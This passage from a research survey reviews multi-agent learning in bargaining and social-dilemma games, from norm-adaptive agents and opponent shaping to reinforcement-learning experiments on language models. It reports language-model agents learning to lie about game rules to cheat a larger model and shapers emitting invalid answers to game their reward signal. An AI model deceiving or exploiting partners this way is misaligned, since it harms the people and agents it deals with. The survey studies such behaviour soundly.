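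| Row agent's norm | Column agent's norm | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | Always Bach | 4 | 1 |
| Always Stravinsky | Always Stravinsky | 1 | 4 |
| Take turns, Bach first | Take turns, Bach first | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Always Bach | Always Stravinsky | 0 | 0 |
| Always Stravinsky | Always Bach | 0 | 0 |
| Always Bach | Take turns | 2 | 0.5 |
| Take turns, Bach first | Take turns, Stravinsky first | 0 | 0 |

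Two agents with the same norm always share a reward of 5. In the fourth row, each agent selfishly insists on its own favourite concert and gets nothing, when it could have had 1 by giving way. Agents can also fail without being selfish. In the fifth row, each goes to the other's favourite, and in the last row, both take turns but disagree about who goes first.

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* (Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, working draft, March 2021) argues that research on cooperation has neglected these problems. Most of the games used in that research have a single cooperative outcome that everyone accepts. A later paper, *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), defines a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently.

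Taken literally, this definition also covers the IPD. The equilibrium where one player defects every third round is Pareto-optimal, and the defector prefers it to full cooperation. The IPD is easier because the usual standards for choosing among efficient outcomes all select full cooperation. The concert game above is also fairly easy in this respect because its payoffs are symmetric. The players could toss a coin that both can see, and each would have an expected payoff of 2.5.

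### When standards of fairness disagree

The experiments use an asymmetric version, where a shared Bach concert pays 4 and 1 but a shared Stravinsky concert pays 2 to each player. Three common standards then recommend three different outcomes:

| Standard | What it maximises | Recommended outcome | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Total reward | Always Bach | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | Reward of the worse-off player | Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 |
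| Nash | Product of the players' gains over no agreement | Each concert half the time | 3, 1.5 |

The two players' payoffs add up to 5 for Bach and 4 for Stravinsky, so maximizing the total favors Bach. The product of their payoffs is 4 for either concert alone but 4.5 for an even mixture, so maximizing the product favors the mixture. Both standards treat the players impartially, so two designers could both aim to be fair and still build agents that fail to cooperate with each other. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

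Impartial standards rule out some efficient outcomes. If the choice were between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second would be Pareto-optimal, but an agent could not use any of the three standards to justify insisting on it, because its total is lower, its division is less equal and its worse-off player gets less.

### Self-play and cross-play in the experiments

In the draft, Stastny and colleagues trained two kinds of agent in the repeated asymmetric game. The first used LOLA with exact gradients and memory-one policies. The second was a variant of Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent, which punishes departures from a cooperative policy. Some of these agents kept the original, utilitarian aim of maximising total reward, while others were inequity-averse, maximising total reward minus a penalty for unequal rewards. The table gives average rewards per round, with 40 training runs for each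 kind of agent:

| Agents | Partner | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Same run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA | Different run | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Both utilitarian | Same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both utilitarian | Different run | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse | Same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both inequity-averse | Different run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One utilitarian, one inequity-averse | Different run | 0.00 | 0.00 |

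LOLA agents lost half their joint reward when paired with agents from other training runs. Although they had not been given a standard, most runs ended close to one of the three outcomes above, and agents from different runs often had incompatible policies. By contrast, the later paper reports that every cross-play pair of LOLA agents cooperated in the IPD.

For the second kind of agent, separate training barely reduced rewards when both agents had the same standard, but agents with different standards earned nothing. One agent kept choosing Bach and the other Stravinsky, regardless of which player had which standard. Neither treated the other's choice as defection or had any way to respond to a partner with a different standard.

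The later paper adds the Coin Game and an asymmetric bargaining version of it, where two coins appear at a time. Both players must step onto the Cooperation coin together to collect it, and only the player of the matching colour can collect the Disagreement coin. Always taking the Cooperation coin maximises the total payoff but benefits one player more. Under a standard that values equality, the other player can therefore sometimes take the Disagreement coin.

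Stastny and colleagues scored each pair of agents by the standard that rated its result highest, with 1 as the best possible score. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents typically cooperated with partners they had not trained with. In the two bargaining games, scores for such pairs fell slightly when both agents used the same standard and sharply when they did not.

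Some of the detailed comparisons are less reliable. Nearly all the LOLA agents in the bargaining Coin Game learned roughly egalitarian policies, so the researchers divided them into two groups based on small differences. The researchers also discarded utilitarian agents that had learned the egalitarian outcome in the concert game. A company that did not check which norm its agent had learned could deploy one with a norm it did not intend.

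### Norm-adaptive policies

To reduce these failures, Stastny and colleagues gave agents a set of acceptable standards instead of a single one. They call a policy norm-adaptive if it can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. Their version works as follows:

1. The agent picks a standard from its set and follows the matching cooperative policy.
2. If the co-player's behaviour fits a different standard, the agent picks again from its set.
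3. If the behaviour looks like defection instead, the agent punishes it.

The order matters because, in the bargaining Coin Game, agents with only one standard had punished partners for following another impartial standard.

Suppose both agents accept the same n standards, choose among them at random and notice every mismatch. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/n, so they average n − 1 mismatches before they agree, which is one with two standards and 99 with a hundred. An agent with a long list should therefore favour the standards its partner is most likely to hold.

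In the concert game, norm-adaptive agents came close to the best achievable rewards, and coordination failed only when the two sets had no standard in common. The scores for the bargaining Coin Game were:

| First agent accepts | Second agent: utilitarian only | Second agent: inequity-averse only | Second agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
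| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pairing scored 0.12. Making only the second agent flexible raised this to 0.69, and making only the first flexible raised it to 0.91. The opposite pairing of single standards scored 0.92 with neither agent flexible, probably because each agent had the standard that favoured its partner, so neither took a coin that the other would punish it for taking.

### Why flexibility can be exploited

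An agent that accepts both standards will end up following whichever one its partner insists on. The draft tests this with a simple protocol for the asymmetric concert game. Before play, the agents announce which standards they accept. If the lists overlap, the protocol picks a shared standard at random, and otherwise each agent falls back on its own favourite. The payoffs are:

| | Second player insists on equality | Second player accepts both |
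|---|---|---|
| **First player insists on the highest total** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **First player accepts both** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both players are flexible, the first can raise its reward from 3 to 4 by insisting on the convention it prefers, and the second can raise its reward from 1.5 to 2 in the same way. If both insist, they get nothing. Choosing between flexibility and insistence is therefore a game of Chicken, and DUOS and M-FOS mostly ended up with both players insisting. In a pure coordination game, by contrast, an agent loses nothing by accepting every convention.

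The later paper argues that no equilibrium policy can avoid this problem entirely. Suppose the first player follows a utilitarian equilibrium and the second an egalitarian one. The first player can get at most 2, its payoff in the egalitarian equilibrium, because otherwise it would gain by deviating from that equilibrium. For example, if the second player were flexible enough to reach (4, 1) with a utilitarian partner, the first player would gain by insisting on that outcome. By the same reasoning, the second player can get at most 1, its payoff in the utilitarian equilibrium.

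The limit of (2, 1) is much better than the (0, 0) that the inflexible agents earned. Two agents could reach it by attending one concert together in a third of the rounds, attending the other together in another third, and going to different concerts in the rest. Some compromise is possible without rewarding insistence, but the agents have to give up part of the available gain.

### What a better model of the co-player adds

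A model of the co-player can help with the second step of the norm-adaptive method. If the agent recognises that its co-player is following another reasonable standard, it can avoid punishing the co-player and look for a standard both accept. Stastny and colleagues made this easier by giving agents full knowledge of each other's rewards and a short list of possible standards. An agent meeting a stranger would have to infer the stranger's rewards and the possible standards, and the stranger might have reason to misrepresent its preferences.

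Even a perfect model of the other agent does not settle who should give way. If a selfish agent correctly predicts that its partner will always choose Stravinsky, it does best to choose Stravinsky too. If it knows that its partner will yield, it does best to hold out for its own preference. If the two have chosen differently and each predicts that the other will not change, both switch and fail to coordinate again.

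The draft takes an example from Thomas Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining. A buyer's agent has authority to pay $16,000 for a house and would need several months to get permission to pay more. A seller who knows this will concede, unless the seller has made a binding commitment to $19,000. In the same way, an agent whose policy was fixed in training may have an advantage over one that learns about its partner and adapts.

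*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) reports this pattern in a similar game, usually called Battle of the Sexes. When two agents of one type played each other, each stuck to its preferred outcome and both earned 0. When an agent of this type played any of the learning agents, the learner adapted and the other agent got its preferred outcome.

Training against varied partners has a similar weakness. *ConventionPlay* (2026) reports that balancing the conventions in a pool of training partners raised an agent's normalised return with new partners by up to 40% in a collaborative game. But in a bargaining game, an agent trained to respond as well as possible to partners with fixed norms would learn to give way to all of them. To learn when to hold out, it would also need partners that adapt to its behaviour.

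### Melting Pot and unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot is a suite of multi-player game worlds designed to test agents with partners they did not meet in training. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that used four of these games, including a seven-player Cleanup. Teams could train agents in each game but did not know which other agents would be in the final test. In "visitor" scenarios, a few of a team's agents joined a larger group of strangers and had to fit in with its habits. In "resident" scenarios, the team's agents were the majority and had to keep cooperating when strangers joined.

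On 51 new scenarios, 8 of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier baseline. But the contest scored only the average reward of a team's own agents, and strangers often did badly when they played with agents from high-scoring teams. In one territory game, two agents from the same team eliminated the only stranger, then divided the land between them. The winning entry used hand-written rules for each game, including a way to tell its own agents from strangers.

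Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest to find out which abilities had earned the points. They used labels showing whether each scenario required abilities such as reciprocity or following conventions. A statistical model estimated each entry's chance of success on each requirement, and a base rate for when the requirement was absent. High-scoring entries had higher base rates, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and following conventions.

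The model predicted some entries' scores poorly, and Tešić and colleagues drew up ability profiles only for those it predicted reasonably well. Only a few scenarios tested some of the abilities, so individual estimates are uncertain. Still, the reanalysis and the strangers' losses together are good evidence that an agent can score highly among strangers without cooperating with them. Trivedi and colleagues recommend also measuring how the other agents fare.

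The choice of unfamiliar partners also affects what a test measures. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tests its agent in a Melting Pot mining game with three kinds of official partner: cooperators, defectors and a mixed type. These partners test whether an agent can recognise cooperation, but not whether it can agree with a cooperative partner that has a different idea of a fair division.

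*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's successor, which came closer to testing this. Agents built on a language model haggled over prices, negotiated an alliance between villages and chose a pub with friends who had different favourites. The average score was 0.43, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. Having to negotiate lowered an agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points, as did having to follow conventions. All the agents used Gemma 2 9B, a small model by current standards, so the scores are weak evidence of what today's models can do.

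## Whether the results hold in larger games and in language models

Most of the results so far come from small two-player games. Some incentives to cooperate weaken in larger games. Whether the results hold in language models is a separate question, because these models start with habits learned from human text rather than with random policies.

### What gets harder with scale

Retaliation takes longer when cooperating and defecting are long sequences of actions. Suppose a defection brings a player 1 at once, and the co-player needs d steps to retaliate, which costs the defector 2. The defection is then worth

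1 − 2γ^d.

At γ = 0.96, this is negative if retaliation comes within 16 steps and positive if it takes 17 or more. The co-player can make up for the delay by punishing for longer, but then it has more to learn.

Partial observation also weakens deterrence, because the co-player cannot retaliate against a defection it does not notice. At γ = 0.96, even a co-player that retaliates in the next round against every defection it notices has to notice more than about 52% of them to deter defection.

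Shaping agents also have to learn from delayed rewards. A move that changes how a co-player learns raises the agent's reward only after the co-player has updated its policy, perhaps many times, so the agent has to work out which of its many earlier moves was responsible. Evolution strategies avoid this problem by evaluating whole policies. They create many randomly altered copies of an agent's network, play a full run with each copy, and shift the network towards the copies that got the most reward.

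### SHAPER

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, designed SHAPER to extend shaping to larger games. A shaping agent needs to remember the current episode to reciprocate, and earlier episodes to see how its co-player is learning. M-FOS uses two networks for this, while SHAPER uses a single recurrent network that keeps its memory between episodes and clears it only when a new co-player arrives.

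To test whether the longer memory helped, Khan and colleagues erased it between episodes of repeated Matching Pennies. When episodes lasted two rounds, SHAPER's winnings fell from 0.5 per round to zero. When they lasted 100 rounds, erasing the memory made no difference, because a single episode gave SHAPER enough information about its co-player.

The Coin Game turned out to be a poor test of shaping. The Good Shepherd, an earlier shaping method with no memory, earned 5.4 per episode against a naive learner, compared with 4.6 for SHAPER. The screen does not record who took which coin, but if both players and a coin are on the same square, both players probably went for the same coin. A trained agent could also hold back a beginner's learning by collecting every coin first.

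The main test was IPD in the Matrix, a Melting Pot game in which two players see only part of a grid and pick up Cooperate and Defect coins. When one player hits the other with a beam, both receive a prisoner's dilemma payoff. Each player's coins determine its probability of cooperating, so a player with one Cooperate coin and three Defect coins cooperates 25% of the time. The table gives rewards per episode, with standard deviations over 100 runs:

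| Agent | Agent's reward | Naive partner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 22.4 ± 1.1 | 21.5 ± 0.7 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.2 ± 1.3 | 24.4 ± 0.8 |
| M-FOS, trained with evolution strategies | 15.5 ± 1.3 | 23.9 ± 0.9 |
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | 7.4 ± 0.2 | 7.3 ± 0.2 |
| Naive learner | 5.6 ± 0.0 | 5.6 ± 0.0 |

SHAPER and its partner both earned about four times as much as two naive learners. In the ordinary IPD, by contrast, SHAPER pushed its partner down to −2.8 per round, below the −2 each player gets from mutual defection. M-FOS earned twice as much when trained with evolution strategies as when trained with PPO.

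These gains are weak evidence that reciprocity works in larger games. In early episodes, SHAPER picked up almost every coin, especially the Defect coins, so its partner could collect only Cooperate coins and had no means of defecting. The partner earned rewards while holding Cooperate coins and learned to prefer them. The Good Shepherd achieved most of the same rise in joint reward without memory.

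Shapers that had trained against naive learners did not always cooperate with one another. Two copies of SHAPER earned 16.5 each, but SHAPER earned only 7.3 against M-FOS, which earned 5.1. Both scores are close to what two naive learners earn. SHAPER and M-FOS also did little better than mutual defection in the ordinary IPD.

### Groups of three to five players

It is hard to punish one member of a group without hurting the rest. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) tested SHAPER and LOLA in groups of three to five. In their version of the IPD, a player who defects gains 1 and takes 2 from every other player. Defecting to punish one free-rider therefore also takes 2 from everyone who cooperated.

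The group version of Advantage Alignment in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* has the same limitation. It does not track which player caused a bad result, so if one player harms the agent, the added term favours actions that are bad for the other players as a whole.

Some group games also require a majority to cooperate. In the commons game used by Souly and colleagues, a contribution costs 3, and everyone receives 5 if enough players contribute. A player's contribution changes the result only if the others are exactly one short of the required number. If the others choose at random, the incentives are:

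| Players | Contributors needed | Chance that one contribution decides the result | Average gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 50% | −0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 37.5% | −1.1 |
| 5 | 3 | 37.5% | −1.1 |

A learner surrounded by random players is therefore better off not contributing, and more clearly so in the larger groups.

With one shaper among naive learners, SHAPER produced higher total rewards than LOLA in most games, but the advantage of both methods over naive learning shrank as groups grew. SHAPER exploited its partners in every three-player game. It had the most difficulty in the commons game and the Stag Hunt, where a majority has to cooperate.

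Adding more shapers helped in Snowdrift, where one player is enough to clear the road and the shapers could leave the work to a naive learner. In the IPD, total reward was highest when about a third of the group were shapers. When most of the group were shapers, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that the total fell. In the commons game and the Stag Hunt, two shapers could coordinate in a group of three, with one cooperating and the other free-riding, but they failed to coordinate in larger groups.

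Each run in these experiments lasted 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds, and SHAPER updated its network only at the end of a run. Training a large language model over runs of that length would be very expensive.

### Training a language model to shape its partner

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, from October 2025, adapts SHAPER to language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* calls its method ShapeLLM, and uses written summaries in place of a recurrent network's memory:

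1. The shaper and its partner both start from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Each sees the rules, the payoffs and the last pair of moves, and answers with a single letter.
2. The shaper also sees how often each pair of moves has occurred since the current trial began.
3. After each episode of 20 rounds, the partner uses PPO to increase its reward per episode.
4. After five episodes, the shaper uses PPO to increase its total reward over all 100 rounds.

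After training, each pair played another 100 games. The table gives average rewards per round with 95% confidence intervals:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 1.00 ± 0.00 each | 3.96 ± 0.01 | 0.10 ± 0.04 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03 ± 0.09, 0.03 ± 0.09 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | −0.99 ± 0.01 |
| Chicken | 2.00 ± 0.58 each | 2.98 ± 0.01 | 1.01 ± 0.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 ± 0.52 each | 3.96 ± 0.02 | 3.96 ± 0.02 |
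| IPD with changed payoffs for the shaper | 1.00 ± 0.00 each | 5.88 ± 0.03 | 2.86 ± 0.02 |

In this IPD, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The shaper ended up defecting almost every time while its partner cooperated. The partner could have raised its reward from 0.10 to at least 1 by always defecting. The final games were played after training had ended, so they do not show how long the partner would have kept cooperating if it had continued to learn.

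The researchers chose action labels that made the partner initially cooperate about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaper earned at least 3.95 in every case, and the partner at most 0.07, so the result did not depend on the partner cooperating from the start.

Another control gave one naive learner a count of past moves in the current episode, without training it as a shaper. In the IPD, both players still ended up defecting. In Chicken, the player with the count usually made its partner swerve when both used the letters S and G, but always swerved itself when its partner used N and M instead. The letters changed how often each model swerved at the start, which determined the equilibrium the pair reached.

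For the last row of the table, the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, while its reward for exploiting a cooperator stayed at 4. Mutual cooperation was therefore the shaper's best outcome. The partner kept the usual payoffs, so the test shows that a shaper rewarded most for mutual cooperation can lead a selfish learner to cooperate. It is not evidence that a selfish shaper will cooperate in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

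The Stag Hunt gives cleaner evidence because both players kept the game's ordinary payoffs. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hunting hare, whereas pairs with a shaper consistently learned to hunt stag. M-FOS had achieved the same result with small policies. In both cases, the shaper gained by helping its partner.

Delayed credit made learning difficult even over 100 rounds. At the start of a trial, the shaper had to predict its reward for the whole trial, and its early errors were so large that they swamped the signal for improving its play. Some shapers learned to give invalid answers because this made their rewards easier to predict. The researchers gave prediction errors less weight and chose some learning settings separately for each game.

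### Ordinary reinforcement learning makes language models greedy

Language models often cooperate before they are trained on these games. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this cooperation survives ordinary reinforcement learning. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families were each trained to maximize their own reward in three two-player games, and all of them learned greedy strategies. In the IPD, every model's payoff started above the mutual-defection level and gradually fell to it. Games of random length gave similar results, so the decline was not caused by fixing the number of rounds in advance.

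Trust-and-Split, the most complex of the games, lets the players talk. In each of ten rounds, each player receives a private rock-paper-scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, then both state how many coins they want. The models learned to tell the truth about their hands and then ask for all ten coins. If both players ask for all ten, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5 per player. If the player with the winning hand takes all ten, the average is 50.

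Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 7B with Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to the usual update so that agents learn to reciprocate. They made two changes to suit language models. To judge how well a game had gone, they compared it with other games that had the same random events, instead of training a critic. They also had the agent play half of its games against earlier versions of itself. The table gives average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split, with standard deviations over eight training runs:

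| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 ± 0.0 | 27.5 ± 0.0 |
| Trained on joint reward | Trained on joint reward | 49.9 ± 0.1 | 49.9 ± 0.1 |
| Trained on joint reward | Greedy | 17.5 ± 1.4 | 50.6 ± 0.3 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 ± 8.5 | 41.6 ± 8.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 ± 1.4 | 30.0 ± 1.4 |
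| Advantage Alignment | Trained on joint reward | 44.9 ± 6.3 | 37.1 ± 9.6 |

Agents trained on joint reward did best with each other but were easy to exploit. Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy partners and took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. Two of the eight training runs failed and produced greedy agents. The other six must have averaged about 46 in self-play. The two failures also make the method look slightly harder to exploit than it is, because greedy agents lose little to other greedy agents.

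A stronger test is to train a new agent to exploit a fixed one. Against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, the new agent got the highest reward by cooperating. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, it learned to cheat by sometimes claiming that scissors beat rock, to make its hand appear to win, and the larger model accepted this. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, the new agent learned a similar trick. Neither GPT model is among today's strongest, so the results do not show how easily the strongest models can be exploited.

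Removing one part of the method at a time shows where the cooperation comes from. The table gives average self-play rewards over three runs. In Split, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking, and greedy play earns 82.5:

| Training | IPD | Split | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
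| Without comparing games that share random events | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the shaping term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The shaping term was necessary for cooperation in all three games. Playing against earlier versions was also necessary in Split, but it did not produce cooperation without the shaping term. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the IPD but not reliably in the other two games.

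The method still needs the other agent's rewards during training, and Piche and colleagues had to choose the weight on the shaping term separately for each game. The term becomes positive when both players do worse than expected, so if its weight is too high, an agent can increase it by causing bad outcomes for both. When the researchers trained Olmo 3 7B in Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

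Post-training, the general training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may also affect cooperation. *Coopshift* (October 2026) reports that post-training worsens a "memory curse" in language models' cooperation. *OpenSocialJax* (October 2026) evaluated eight language models as agents in sequential social dilemmas with changing environments, which brings tests of language models closer to games like Cleanup.

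### Entropy and shared conventions

Researchers have also applied entropy regularisation to language models, but in tasks where the agents share a goal. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that groups of language models often fail because they have several workable ways to coordinate and no stable rule for choosing among them. To address this, it proposes a quantal response equilibrium in which the exploration strength can vary between agents and situations.

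They prove that only one such equilibrium exists if the lowest exploration strength exceeds a measure of how strongly the agents' incentives depend on one another's policies. Under further conditions, idealised updates converge linearly to this equilibrium. The total reward the agents lose during training, relative to this equilibrium, then stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts.

The theorems do not show that the equilibrium is a good one. The IPD, for example, has a mostly defecting equilibrium at any strength of exploration, as long as that strength is the same in all situations. If exploration is strong enough to leave only one equilibrium, it must be the mostly defecting one, and the agents would converge to it.

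In the simplest example given by Xie and colleagues, strong enough exploration removes the worse convention. Two players each earn 1 if both choose L, 0.7 if both choose R, and 0 if they differ. The game has three equilibria at low exploration strengths, but only one above about 0.26. At a strength of 0.27, each player chooses L about 97% of the time in that equilibrium. Exploration favours L because it is the better reply to a co-player who chooses at random. In some Stag Hunts, strong exploration has the opposite effect and removes the stag outcome.

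In the main experiments, one version of DICE adjusts language models' settings without changing their weights, and another fine-tunes the models. Xie and colleagues directly checked the condition for a unique equilibrium only in a text version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players see each other's cards but not their own. Removing the entropy term lowered the score from 18.7 to 14.3. The score was 16.1 with exploration at a quarter of the default strength and 15.4 with exploration at four times the default. Moderate exploration therefore worked best, as it did in the dilemma with environmental feedback.

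On six reasoning and planning tests, the version that adjusts settings improved accuracy by a reported average of 4.3 percentage points over comparable methods. Part of this gain came from choosing the best of eight attempts. With a single attempt, it scored 1.3 points higher than three agents with fixed settings. These results give some support to the claim that entropy helps agents settle on a convention, but no agent in these tests could gain by exploiting another.

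### Which findings have carried over

The evidence differs by method and by type of game:

| Finding in small games | Larger games | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learners tend to defect | Repeated in IPD in the Matrix | Repeated in several model families |
| Shapers can exploit naive learners | Repeated in the Coin Game, but both players gained in IPD in the Matrix | Repeated in two-player matrix games |
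| Shaping agents can cooperate with each other | Mixed results, with failures in groups that need a majority | Repeated in most runs with Qwen, but failed with Olmo |
| Entropy can remove a defecting outcome | Only weak evidence, from a spatial public goods game | Not tested in these studies, whose entropy experiments used shared goals |
| Training against varied partners can produce cooperation | Some support from a simplified Cleanup, with partners that already knew the game | Random or naive partners not tested; earlier versions alone were not enough |

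A method that works in a matrix game may not work in a larger game. DUOS shaped naive learners in the IPD but became an ordinary learner in the Coin Game.

The experiments with trained language models leave out two of the difficulties that matter most in larger games. All the social dilemmas had two players, so no player had to punish a free-rider without hurting cooperators. Players also learned each other's moves after every round. An agent negotiating for a company may never find out whether the other side lied, or may find out too late to retaliate.
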